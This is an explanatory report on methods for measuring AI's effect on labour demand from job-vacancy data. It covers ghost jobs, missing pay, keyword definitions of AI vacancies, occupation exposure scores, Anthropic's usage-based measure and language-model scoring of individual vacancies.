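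Employers also advertise jobs that they never fill. Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, classed about 19% of the vacancies on job boards in the second quarter of 2026 as "ghost jobs", according to Allwork.Space's *Nearly 1 In 5 Job Ads May Be Fake “Ghost Jobs”* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which 40% of employers said that in 2024 they had advertised at least one role they did not intend to fill. The 40% includes employers that placed only one such advertisement, so it gives little idea of the share of vacancies that were fake. An unfilled vacancy may still be real. An interviewee told SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, that some jobs take very long to fill and that recruiters often forget to remove old advertisements.

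Some advertisements stay up for years. In the National Labor Exchange, a quarter of vacancies last more than 90 days and a tenth more than 180, according to *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025). Twenty advertisements stayed up for all 16 years of the data. In LinkUp's data, the median advertisement lasts 23 days, after the researchers removed those older than 180 days.

A rising share of ghost jobs, which employers advertise but don't intend to fill, would distort the trend in vacancies, though a steady share would not. If a phone company advertises 100 posts in each of two years but intends to fill 90 in the first and 81 in the second, its demand for workers falls by 10% while the vacancy count stays the same. Arizona senator Ruben Gallego argues, in letters reported by Fortune, that AI on hiring platforms has increased ghost jobs by making it easier to advertise. If he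 is right, AI could raise the number of vacancies while reducing the number of jobs, and a study of vacancies would understate substitution.

### Posted pay

Missing pay is a bigger problem than missing vacancies, because the employers who state pay may differ from those who don't. Suppose the phone company advertises 60 junior agent posts at $40,000 and 40 senior ones at $60,000, but states the pay only for the junior posts, so average posted pay is $40,000. The next year it states the pay for every post, perhaps because a new state law requires it. Average posted pay rises by 20%, to $48,000, although nobody earns more. Comparing only customer service agents with each other wouldn't help, since all 100 posts are in that occupation.

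Indeed Hiring Lab found that posted pay tracks the earnings of new hires fairly well overall. But in the UK, Ireland, France and the Netherlands, the best-paid tenth of new hires earned more than the top tenth of Indeed's advertisements offered. The researchers suggest that employers are less likely to state pay for such jobs, or that they state a minimum and expect to negotiate. If AI complements expert workers by making them more valuable, the extra pay may therefore go to people in jobs whose advertisements omit pay or give only a starting point.

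### What fixed effects and shares remove

Researchers know about most of these problems and often reply that they don't rely on raw totals. Mäkelä and colleagues argue that the bias matters little to them because they concentrate on knowledge work and compare shares of skills. Others use fixed effects. Whether either answer is good enough depends on how coverage changes, where coverage means the ratio of recorded vacancies to the jobs that employers actually want to fill. For occupation *o* in month *t*,

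log(recorded vacancies) = log(actual vacancies) + *a*~o~ + *b*~t~ + *u*~ot~

Here *a* is the part of an occupation's coverage that stays constant over time, *b* is the part that changes in the same way for all occupations, and *u* is everything else. Fixed effects for occupations remove *a*, including the lasting underrepresentation of construction vacancies. Fixed effects for months remove *b*, including the effect of a new rule that cuts every count by 1%. Using shares also removes *b*, because it affects the numerator and denominator equally.

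Neither method removes *u*. If Lightcast adds a healthcare job board, its data will cover more nursing vacancies but no more programming ones, and the share of vacancies that list AI skills will fall even though no employer has changed its plans. A 3% drift in the coverage of exposed occupations relative to others would be about a third as large as the fall that Cerina and colleagues found. Researchers can't measure such a drift directly because the US has no official count of vacancies by occupation.

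In studies of individual firms, a month without vacancies could also mean either that the firm stopped hiring or that the web crawlers missed its advertisements. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), which uses nearly 194 million Lightcast vacancies from January 2022 to July 2026, counts such months as zero but keeps only companies that averaged at least eight vacancies a month in 2024. This makes a false zero less likely but leaves out most small employers.

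Fixed effects also can't add jobs that nobody advertised online. This is a problem because the comparison group is usually occupations with little exposure to AI, and many of these, such as construction and food service, are among the worst covered in vacancy data. If restaurants and builders move more of their hiring online, their recorded vacancies rise, and demand for programmers or customer service agents appears to fall by comparison, even if employers want as many of them as before.

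## How do researchers decide that a vacancy is for AI work?

Most researchers search the text of vacancies for keywords and count a vacancy as an AI vacancy if it asks for at least one skill on a list. The count therefore depends on which skills are on the list. Acemoglu and colleagues, who treat such vacancies as the "footprints" of AI adoption, drew up two lists.

### What goes on the list

Their main results use a narrow list of 33 skills, mostly techniques and tools such as random forests, machine translation and the programming library Keras. The list doesn't include the bare phrase "artificial intelligence". They also tried a broad list of every skill that Burning Glass grouped under machine learning, AI, natural language processing (software that handles human language) or data science. They used it only as a check because they worried that it would bring in ordinary IT work.

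The OECD has its own counts of AI vacancies. *Demand for AI skills in jobs* (Squicciarini and Nachtigall, 2021) covered Canada, Singapore, the UK and the US. Borgonovi, Calvino and colleagues (2023) extended the work to 14 countries and summarised it on the economics site VoxEU. They count a vacancy as AI work if the advertisement lists at least one specific AI skill or two generic ones.

Researchers now often start with Lightcast's ready-made category, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". *Pay and Beyond* (2025), a study of what employers offer for AI skills, uses all 279 skills in it. Mäkelä and colleagues leave out its two most generic terms, "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", because employers may use these to describe themselves rather than the job. They mention this exclusion only in the appendix.

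| Study | Terms that count | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, narrow list | 33 techniques and tools | 1 |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, broad list | All skills in four groups, including data science | 1 |
| Borgonovi and colleagues | Generic and specific AI skills | 2 generic or 1 specific |
| *Pay and Beyond* | Lightcast's AI category, 279 skills | 1 |
| Mäkelä and colleagues | The same category without its two most generic terms | 1 |

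Suppose a phone company advertises for an analyst who knows Python and machine learning, and for a network engineer who knows dynamic routing, which usually means choosing the best path for data as traffic changes. On Acemoglu and colleagues' narrow list, only the analyst's job is an AI vacancy. On Mäkelä and colleagues' list, only the engineer's is, because they dropped "machine learning" and kept "dynamic routing", which Lightcast files under AI. They also kept "text retrieval systems", which appears in 5,800 of their vacancies, nearly twice as many as generative AI.

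The generic terms matter most because they are so common. In Mäkelä and colleagues' US sample of about 10 million vacancies, "Artificial Intelligence" appears in 46,187 and "Deep Learning" in 8,897. Some of the 46,187 also list a more specific skill, so they count as AI vacancies anyway. The rest go into the comparison group of non-AI vacancies, even if the employer wants someone who knows about AI. Leaving out "Artificial Intelligence" removes some false matches but makes the two groups more alike than they should be.

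Different rules also give different shares for the same country and year. Borgonovi and colleagues at the OECD found that 0.84% of US vacancies in 2022 asked for AI skills. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) puts the share for 2025 at about 2.5% and the rise since 2022 at 72%, which implies about 1.5% in 2022. Revisions to the data may account for some of the gap, but Lightcast also counts vacancies that contain only a single generic term, which the OECD does not.

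Requiring an advertisement to list more AI skills can reduce errors. *Pay and Beyond* repeated its analysis with thresholds of two and three skills and found results in the same direction and of roughly the same size, which supports its estimates of pay. But a higher threshold also changes which jobs are in the sample. An advertisement for a machine-learning engineer may list six AI skills, while one for a marketing manager may list only ChatGPT, so raising the threshold removes the marketing jobs first.

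Lists also go out of date. The one from Acemoglu and colleagues includes Mahout and Word2vec, tools from the 2010s, but nothing on generative AI, so it would miss many of today's AI vacancies. Lightcast updates its list every year. For the 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of AI statistics, it added 24 skills and a new group for agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself (Lightcast, *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

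A longer list of AI skills could make growth look faster than it is, but the effect here is small. The share of US vacancies listing agentic skills rose from 0.06% in 2024 to 0.23% in 2025, while the share of all AI vacancies rose by about 0.9 percentage points. Adding agentic skills to the list therefore explains at most a fifth of the increase, and probably less, because many of those vacancies also list older AI skills.

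### People who build AI and people who use it

A list of skills doesn't separate an engineer who trains speech-recognition models from a marketing manager who drafts advertisements with ChatGPT. Mäkelä and colleagues instead separate AI-creators from AI-users by occupation, but they did not run pay regressions for the individual user occupations because these had too few vacancies.

Some AI vacancies fit neither group. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which republishes Lightcast's series, notes that the definition also covers AI ethics and governance. A bank's vacancy for a lawyer to write its rules on AI could therefore count as an AI vacancy. Skills in ethics, governance and regulation appeared in only 0.05% of US vacancies in 2025.

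Other researchers classify advertisements with a language model instead of matching words. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) uses a model to sort AI-related freelance jobs into eight types. These include building AI systems, integrating them, using AI to do professional work, and doing non-AI work for AI companies. The last type covers jobs that a word search could easily misclassify, such as designing a brochure for a chatbot company.

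A language model's classifications still depend on the question that researchers give it. *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (2026) uses a single yes-or-no question about whether a vacancy requires skills in AI, data science or data analytics. A vacancy for an analyst who only charts monthly sales would count, so the answers can't show how far AI itself has spread.

### When an advertisement mentions AI for another reason

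Employers sometimes mention AI in vacancies for reasons unrelated to the work. To study this, Indeed Hiring Lab took several hundred thousand US vacancies from July 2024 to June 2025 that contained at least one of 591 AI keywords. It extracted the words around each mention, used software to group them into themes, and assigned each vacancy to the theme that fitted best.

Only 52% of the vacancies that mentioned AI were mainly about building it or using it directly. About a quarter gave no clear context, with phrases such as "we are an AI-first company". Another 14% referred to AI tools that the employer used for recruitment, and these accounted for 95% of the AI mentions in food preparation jobs. For example, a restaurant might invite cooks to apply through an automated text service, though the job requires no knowledge of AI. The keyword "AI" appeared in nearly 74% of the vacancies, and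 "ChatGPT" in only 2%.

Lightcast's counts should contain fewer such errors, because its software looks for skills rather than any mention of AI, but they will still contain some. In *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, written for Lightcast, Magrini (2025) accepts that some employers use AI terms as buzzwords.

A change in the law can also put the word "AI" into advertisements. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with 25 or more staff to disclose in their job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants. In July, Wilson (2026), in *Ontario*, reported that the share of the province's vacancies mentioning AI had tripled. Some of that rise may come from these disclosures rather than from demand for AI skills, and counting that part as adoption by the hiring teams would be a mistake.

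Companies that sell AI cause a different problem, because their AI vacancies are genuine but show production rather than use. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore exclude the information sector and professional and business services, where AI vacancies are most common. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI vacancies made up 13.2% and 6.5% of all vacancies in these sectors in 2025, compared with 5.3% in finance and 4.7% in manufacturing. The exclusion is crude. American statistics include telephone companies in the information sector, so a phone company that buys a chatbot for its call centre is excluded along with the firm that made it.

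### Growth, pay and the current share

Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues (2021) gave the first detailed account of AI vacancies in the US, in *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market*. They found that demand for AI skills rose sharply between 2010 and 2019 and was highest in IT occupations, followed by architecture and engineering, the sciences and management. Firms that wanted more AI skills tended to have higher market values, hold more cash and spend more on research.

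They also found that AI vacancies offered higher pay, with the largest premium for managers. In the published article, the premium was 11% among vacancies within the same firm and 5% among vacancies with the same job title. The second figure is lower partly because AI skills are more common in jobs that pay well anyway. Firms with a high share of AI vacancies also offered more for their non-AI vacancies, so some of the raw pay gap comes from which firms hire AI specialists.

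PwC (2026), a consultancy that also uses Lightcast data, reports a much larger wage premium of 73% worldwide for AI roles in manufacturing in 2025. PwC suggests that these roles are concentrated in highly specialised and technically complex work. If so, the premium largely reflects the difference in pay between specialist engineers and everyone else in the industry, and it doesn't show that an engineer who learned to use AI would earn 73% more.

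Stanford HAI, using Lightcast's data, estimates that AI vacancies made up 2.56% of US vacancies in 2025, or about a million advertisements. The share was 4.69% in Singapore, 1.93% in the UK and 0.81% in New Zealand. Generative AI skills appeared in 0.41% of US vacancies, less than half the share that listed machine-learning skills.

Indeed's figures are higher. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that 4.2% of US vacancies mentioned AI in December 2025 and nearly 5% did by the end of February 2026. Its keywords include "data science", and it counts mentions of AI that don't describe a skill. In its earlier study, 52% of the vacancies that mentioned AI were mainly about building or using it. If that was still true in December, such jobs would have been about 2.2% of all US vacancies.

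The share of vacancies that mention AI can also rise because other hiring falls. At the end of 2025, vacancies mentioning AI on Indeed were 134% above their level of February 2020, while all vacancies were only 6% above it. On the Australian job site SEEK, advertisements citing AI skills rose by 72.6% in the year to October 2026 while all advertisements fell by 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. The share of advertisements citing AI skills therefore rose by about 84%, more than the 72.6% rise in their number.

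### Using AI without advertising for it

A phone company that subscribes to a ready-made chatbot, or trains its current staff to set one up, posts no AI vacancy. Magrini adds that some employers may consider AI skills too common to mention. As chatbots become as ordinary as email, fewer advertisements could ask for chatbot skills even as chatbot use grows.

AI vacancies and AI adoption can diverge, as they did around ChatGPT's release. The number of vacancies mentioning AI on Indeed almost tripled between February 2020 and March 2022, then fell rapidly because employers were hiring fewer data and software specialists. The share of vacancies mentioning AI began to rise again only in mid-2023. A researcher who used AI vacancies to measure adoption would have concluded that employers were retreating from AI during ChatGPT's first months. This is a serious weakness for studies of 2018 to 2023,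 because generative AI arrived in that period.

AI use is now far more widespread than mentions of AI in vacancies. A survey cited in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found that more than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2025. In Indeed Hiring Lab's own survey, about 43% of US workers reported using AI regularly at work in 2025, roughly ten times the share of vacancies that mentioned it. Even in data and analytics, where employers mention AI most, 55% of vacancies didn't mention it.

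Employers show a similar gap. Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines* reports that 95% of employers had no AI vacancies and that 1% of companies placed 90% of all AI vacancies. Yet 88% of the organisations in a McKinsey survey cited by Stanford HAI used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025. The two sources cover different employers, and Indeed's include many small ones, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

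AI vacancies are therefore a reasonable measure of demand for people whose AI skills employers think worth mentioning, most of whom build or run AI systems, but a poor measure of who uses AI. Some later studies look more narrowly for vacancies for "integrators", who bring generative AI into a company's work, but these also miss employers that use AI without hiring an integrator.

Some companies use AI without advertising AI jobs, which can make the effect of AI on other jobs look smaller than it is. Suppose AI cuts vacancies for customer service agents by 10% at every company that uses it. A researcher compares companies that have AI vacancies with companies that have none, but half of the second group have bought a chatbot. Agent vacancies fall by 10% in the first group and 5% in the second, so the comparison shows only half of the true effect.

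## How do researchers score how much of an occupation AI could do?

Exposure scores don't depend on whether an employer has bought AI or mentions it in job advertisements. A researcher gives every vacancy in an occupation the same score, so a phone company's advertisement for a customer service agent scores the same as a hotel's.

### From tasks to vacancies

Most scores start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes what people do in each occupation. A recent version covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026). O\*NET also rates how much each occupation relies on each of 52 abilities, such as number facility and written comprehension.

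Researchers rate each task or ability for how well AI can handle it, then take a weighted average:

occupation score = sum of (weight of each task × score of that task)

Some teams weight all of an occupation's tasks equally, while others give more weight to important tasks or those that take more time. The weights add up to one. Researchers then use each vacancy's occupation code to assign it the occupation's score.

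Acemoglu and colleagues scored a workplace by averaging the scores of the occupations it advertised for, weighted by the number of vacancies in each. If a workplace had 80 vacancies for agents (scored 0.6) and 20 for technicians (scored 0.1), its exposure score would be 0.5.

These scores usually stay the same for the whole period of a study. O\*NET resurveys occupations on a rolling five-year cycle, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* points out, so even the list of tasks changes slowly. If a phone company gives its routine questions to a chatbot and rewrites its job advertisements for agents, the agents' score doesn't change. Some teams therefore score each vacancy from its own text.

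### Three scores from before ChatGPT

Felten, Raj and Seamans started with areas in which AI had made progress since 2010, such as image recognition and language modelling. For the 2021 version of their score, they asked 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, whether ten such applications could be used for each of the 52 abilities (Steele and Cruz, 2026, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*). An occupation's score is the sum of its abilities' ratings, weighted by how important and how common each ability is in the occupation. If respondents link speech recognition to understanding spoken language, customer service agents score higher because they need that ability all day. The researchers didn't check whether AI could do any of the agents' specific tasks. The scores, which run from −2.67 to 1.53 with an average of zero, rank occupations and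 don't measure what share of a job AI could do.

Webb used AI patents rather than opinions. He extracted verb-object pairs such as "recognise speech" from the patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. An occupation scores higher if the pairs in its tasks are more common in the patents. Steele and Cruz note that this method gives more weight to inventions that depend on hardware, which developers are likely to patent, than to what a chatbot can do.

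Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock wrote a 23-item rubric to judge whether a task is suitable for machine learning. The items include whether a machine can read the inputs and outputs, whether enough data exist, how routine the task is and how much is at stake if it goes wrong. Online workers scored about 2,000 work activities, and the researchers averaged these scores to get a score for each task and then for each occupation. The averaging leaves little variation between occupations. In Steele and Cruz's version, all occupation scores fall between 2.83 and 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so small rating errors could reorder many occupations.

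The three scores differ for large groups of workers. Acemoglu and colleagues found that office and administrative jobs score high on Felten's measure and on suitability for machine learning, but very low on Webb's. A company that employs mostly office staff could count as highly exposed or barely exposed, depending on which score is used. Sales jobs score high on suitability for machine learning and low on Webb's measure, while professional jobs score high on Felten's measure and low on suitability for machine learning. Webb's score rises strongly with an occupation's wage, but suitability for machine learning has no systematic relationship with wages.

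Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. Webb scored ordinary software separately, and office and sales jobs score high on that measure. The machine-learning rubric also covers tasks that AI might do soon.

Acemoglu and colleagues tested which scores predict the workplaces that went on to advertise for AI skills. With Felten's score, each standard deviation of exposure was associated with 16% more AI vacancies, or 9% after controls for firm size, location and industry. The figures were 7% and 3% with Webb's score, and 4% and −2% with suitability for machine learning. When they also held constant the share of sales and administrative vacancies, Felten's figure barely changed, Webb's fell to 0.4%, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the one for machine learning rose to 2%. Much of the conflict between the scores therefore concerns office and sales jobs.

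The team therefore put more weight on Felten's and Webb's scores. This is reasonable only to the extent that AI vacancies are a good sign of AI adoption.

### Could a language model halve the time?

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) scores occupations by how much of their work could be sped up by language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. For each task in O\*NET, the researchers asked whether access to such a model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if ChatGPT alone would be enough, 0.5 if it would also need software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with tasks that O\*NET classes as core counting twice as much as supplemental ones. The researchers call this measure beta, and it has become the standard score for generative AI.

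By this measure, 19% of American workers were in occupations where at least half of the tasks were exposed. The researchers deliberately did not distinguish tasks where AI would help workers from tasks where it would displace them.

Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks. For 81% of tasks, they agreed on whether ChatGPT alone would be enough. Random marking would have produced about 75% agreement, because each marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed in this way. By these figures, GPT-4 marked only about a third of the tasks that the human raters marked. Averaging across tasks cancels some of these errors, and the team reports much better agreement on overall exposure for whole occupations.

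The human raters knew language models well but mostly didn't know the jobs, and they often rated general activities without knowing which occupation each belonged to. One such activity, carrying out sales or other financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques in person and an online merchant emailing a confirmation. The team also acknowledges that GPT-4's ratings can change with the wording of its instructions.

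The 0.5 weight for tasks that need additional software matters even more. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated how many Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5. They got 36.2 million with the usual weight, 5.5 million with a weight of 0 and 74.1 million with a weight of 1. They argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it expresses how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet.

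Eloundou and colleagues' rubric is also dated. It assumed a model that could read no more than 2,000 words at once and had no access to recent facts, while current systems can browse the web and carry out tasks with many steps. When Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks, the models marked 12% to 24% of them as needing additional software, while GPT-4 had marked 41%. In the final scores, which Mouchel and colleagues also fitted to data on actual AI use, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

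### What people use Claude for

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, knows what people ask it to do. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, published in March 2026, combines this information with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. A task counts only if it meets two conditions: they rated it at least 0.5, and people used Claude for it at work often enough. Mouchel and colleagues give the threshold as 100 uses in the sample, or about 0.0025% of the traffic. The task's score is then

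0.5 + 0.5 × share of uses that are automated

A task scores 0.5 if people use Claude only as an assistant and 1 if they always hand the work over to it. Anthropic weights each task by Claude's estimate of the time workers spend on it.

Claude also does the classifying, by answering questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the use was for work (Anthropic, 2026, *Economic primitives*). Anthropic sorts uses into five patterns (Steele and Cruz). Asking Claude to check something, explain something or work through successive drafts counts as augmentation. Giving it a task to complete alone, or with only small corrections, counts as automation. In August 2025, about 40% of use in the Claude app was automation, compared with 70% of use through the interface that companies use to build Claude into their own software.

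These labels describe a conversation, not what happens to a job. An agent who tells Claude to write a letter and sends it unchanged has automated the letter, but may spend the time saved on another customer. Augmentation can still reduce employment, as in Imas's example of the calculator makers.

On Anthropic's measure, computer programmers are the most exposed, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers score 67%. By Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, language models could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, score zero because their tasks rarely or never appeared in the data. The New York Fed's economists put that share at 40% in Liberty Street Economics. They matched the scores to a different official survey, which may explain the difference. They also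 found that less than 10% of workers and vacancies were in occupations scoring 0.4 or more.

### One occupation, two scores

Suppose the phone company employs repair coordinators, an invented occupation with invented numbers. The table scores their five tasks by Eloundou and colleagues' rule and by Anthropic's, weighting tasks by time in both cases so that only the rules differ.

| Task | Share of time | Could AI halve the time? | Capability score | Use of Claude at work | Usage score |
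|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | 24% | Yes, alone | 1 | Common, 40% automated | 0.7 |
| Summarise account histories | 26% | With additional software | 0.5 | Below the threshold | 0 |
| Plan technicians' routes | 20% | With additional software | 0.5 | Below the threshold | 0 |
| Settle complaints in person | 20% | No | 0 | None | 0 |
| Inspect returned equipment | 10% | No | 0 | None | 0 |
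| **Whole occupation** | **100%** | | **0.47** | | **0.17** |

The New York Fed's economists class an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.2 on Anthropic's measure. At that cutoff, repair coordinators are highly exposed by capability but not by usage. Switching from capability to usage scores in a vacancy study would therefore move them from the affected group to the comparison group, even though employers want as many of them as before. If coordinators stopped editing and let Claude write every letter, their usage score would rise to 0.24 and they would return to the affected group.

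The two scores rate coordinators more similarly than these figures suggest, because a cutoff that suits one score doesn't suit the other. Occupations average 0.34 on Eloundou and colleagues' capability measure, as rated by GPT-4, and 0.08 on Anthropic's usage measure. Coordinators are about 0.6 standard deviations above average on the first and 0.7 above on the second. Researchers can reduce this problem by ranking occupations on each score and comparing quarters, or by using standard deviations. The New York Fed's economists also tried other cutoffs and got similar results.

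Real occupations also rank differently on the two measures. Mouchel and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 across 756 occupations, where 1 would mean an identical order. This figure probably overstates the agreement, because Anthropic's measure uses the other one as a filter.

### Deciding in advance who gains and who loses

Some researchers try to separate substitution from complementarity before looking at any jobs data. Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) supplement Felten's score with an index of how likely AI is to complement the worker. They base the index mainly on O\*NET's descriptions of working conditions, such as how serious a mistake would be and how much responsibility the worker has for others. A judge and a clerk may be similarly exposed, but the judge scores higher on complementarity because society is unlikely to let AI pass sentence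 alone.

This is a judgement about law and custom, which can change. It also treats protection as complementarity, although a rule that a human must approve each decision keeps some people employed without making employers want more of them.

Gmyrek and colleagues at the International Labour Organization (ILO) look instead at how exposure varies across an occupation's tasks, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* summarises. For example, with made-up scores, an occupation whose four tasks score 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 has potential for automation, because AI could do most of every task. An occupation whose tasks score 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 has potential for augmentation, because the worker still has plenty to do.

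This approach fits the model by Hampole and colleagues, but it assumes that employers want more of the tasks that AI leaves to people.

*New Frontiers* (2023), a study of new kinds of work in the US from 1940 to 2018, classifies inventions instead of occupations. It uses patents to measure separately the automating innovations that can do an occupation's tasks and the augmenting innovations that complement what the occupation produces. Occupations with more of one kind tend to have more of the other, but augmenting innovations raise demand for an occupation's labour and automating ones lower it. If AI works the same way, a single exposure score combines two opposite effects on labour demand, and labelling a whole occupation as automated or augmented leaves out one of them.

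Studies have linked Anthropic's labels to pay. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) associates augmenting uses with higher wages and automating uses with lower ones. This doesn't show that augmentation raised pay, because well-paid workers may have tasks that are harder to hand over to AI. Steele and Cruz found the distinction between augmenting and automating uses helpful mainly for the few tasks in which one kind clearly dominates. The tasks that leaned most towards augmentation were largely in teaching, counselling and scholarly writing.

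### Capability or usage?

A capability score can cover every task before anyone has adopted AI, but it may overstate what AI does at work. Eloundou and colleagues gave general paediatricians an exposure of 48%. They also rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, although Anthropic had never seen Claude used for it. Capability scores also do little to predict which suitable tasks people will use AI for. Among tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated 0.5 or 1, Mouchel and colleagues tested whether the ratings could distinguish tasks with observed Claude use from those without. Given one task of each kind, choosing by rating identified the one with observed use 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

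A usage score records what people do with AI, but a zero doesn't necessarily mean that nobody uses AI for a task. Lawyers, for example, may use a specialised legal service, which Anthropic can't observe, instead of Claude. People also use different chatbots for different work. Steele and Cruz found that people used ChatGPT heavily at work for making decisions and for getting and interpreting information, whereas Claude's users asked more often for help with advising and teaching. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's score can't serve as independent evidence of adoption because it excludes tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated 0.

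Claude's users are also far from representative of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American jobs but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

Yin and Ogut built ten versions of a usage score, from several rounds of Claude data and from Microsoft's Copilot, and ran the same employment regression with each. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. Replacing Claude's consumer data with its enterprise data reversed the estimate's sign every time, although the company, the task ratings and the method of classifying conversations were the same. When they reweighted the scores to match each occupation's share of US jobs, the estimate based on Claude shrank by 93%, to about zero, while the estimate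 based on Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, shrank by 42%.

Yin and Ogut's correction may go too far. Programmers may be overrepresented because Claude is especially useful for programming, and reweighting removes that information along with the bias. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range. Their estimates also depend on each occupation's share of conversations, whereas Anthropic's formula depends only on whether a task passes a threshold. Extra conversations about a task that has already passed don't raise its score, so Anthropic's published measure is probably less sensitive to an excess of programmers.

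Anthropic tested choices such as the threshold and the half weight for augmentation, and found that changing them hardly affected the ranking of occupations. These tests did not cover whose conversations the measure counts. As partial validation, Anthropic reports that official forecasts of job growth to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for each ten points of exposure, while Eloundou and colleagues' score shows no such link. Yin and Ogut's reweighting cut the association Anthropic found by 45%. Agreement with the forecasts is also weak evidence about the effect of AI, because they are only predictions.

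Timing is also a problem when researchers use Anthropic's score to study vacancies from 2018 to 2023. The score uses conversations from August and November 2025, so hiring in the earlier period could have shaped it, which is reverse causality. A rating of whether AI could do a task is less open to this problem because it doesn't depend on who adopted AI or why.

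## Can each vacancy be scored from its own text?

A language model can score each vacancy by rating the work described in its advertisement. Unlike an occupation's score, this score can change when the employer changes the job.

### What a single score per occupation hides

In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) note that O\*NET's list of tasks for computer programmers changed little between the 2015 and 2026 releases, although programmers' work changed more than once in that time.

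A study with fixed scores would show no change in the content of phone company agents' jobs, even if every phone company switched from agents to chatbots for routine questions.

Fixed scores also hide differences between jobs advertised at the same time. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) scored 283,484 UK Civil Service vacancies from 2018 to 2026. O\*NET gives every economist the same 13 tasks, which score 0.53 on the paper's scale. The 2,818 economist vacancies in the Civil Service averaged 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Across all the vacancies, profession and grade explained only about 11% of the variation in exposure between roles. O\*NET occupations would probably explain more, because there are 923 of them, while the Civil Service has 31 professions, one of which covers about half the roles.

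Exposure varies much more within some occupations than others. In Chinese vacancies, Chen and colleagues found that production workers' exposure rose from about 0.17 in the lowest pay band to 0.48 in a high one, where the advertisements describe quality records and coordination instead of assembly. Java developers did nearly the same work at every level of experience, so an average score describes them well.

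### Reading the tasks in nine million vacancies

The most detailed American study of this kind is *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, by Fangyan Wang, Zaiyan Wei and Yang Wang of Purdue University. They started with 188 million Lightcast vacancies from January 2021 to June 2025. Running a language model on all of them would have cost too much, so they grouped each half-year's vacancies by occupation, industry and seniority, and drew a random 5% from each group. They dropped groups with fewer than 20 vacancies, which held about 0.45% of the total, and were left with 9.37 million vacancies.

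A small language model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B, then listed three to ten tasks for each vacancy. It was instructed to take them from the text and not to guess what people with that job title usually do. It also matched each task to one of the skills that Lightcast had found in the advertisement. Tasks matched to a specialised skill counted twice as much as those matched to a common one, such as communication.

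Next, GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI, labelled each task using Eloundou and colleagues' rule: 1 if a generative AI tool alone could halve the time the task takes, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The vacancy's score is the weighted average of its task labels.

One of their examples is a vacancy for a technical consultant with eight tasks. Seven match specialised skills and one matches a common skill, so the weights add up to 15. Two of the specialised tasks, including building AI agents that search company documents, need additional software. AI tools could speed up the other six directly. The score is therefore (11 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 15, or 0.87. A vacancy for a shop assistant, whose only exposed task is monitoring stock, scores 0.09 by the same rule. (The paper prints 0.07, which leaves out the weights.)

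GPT-5-nano applied the same standard to vacancies from every year, so the scores can't rise just because AI improved. They change only when employers advertise different jobs or describe them differently.

### Up, down and partly back

Average exposure was about 0.40 over the whole period. It peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. The table gives the difference from the 2021 average in selected quarters.

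| Quarter | Difference from 2021 average |
|---|---|
| 2022, first | +0.017 |
| 2022, fourth | +0.003 |
| 2023, second | −0.002 |
| 2023, third | −0.018 |
| 2024, third | −0.006 |
| 2025, second | −0.020 |

By the last quarter the recovery had disappeared. These movements are small. A fall of 0.02 would result if every vacancy had ten equally weighted tasks and one vacancy in five replaced a fully exposed task with an unexposed one.

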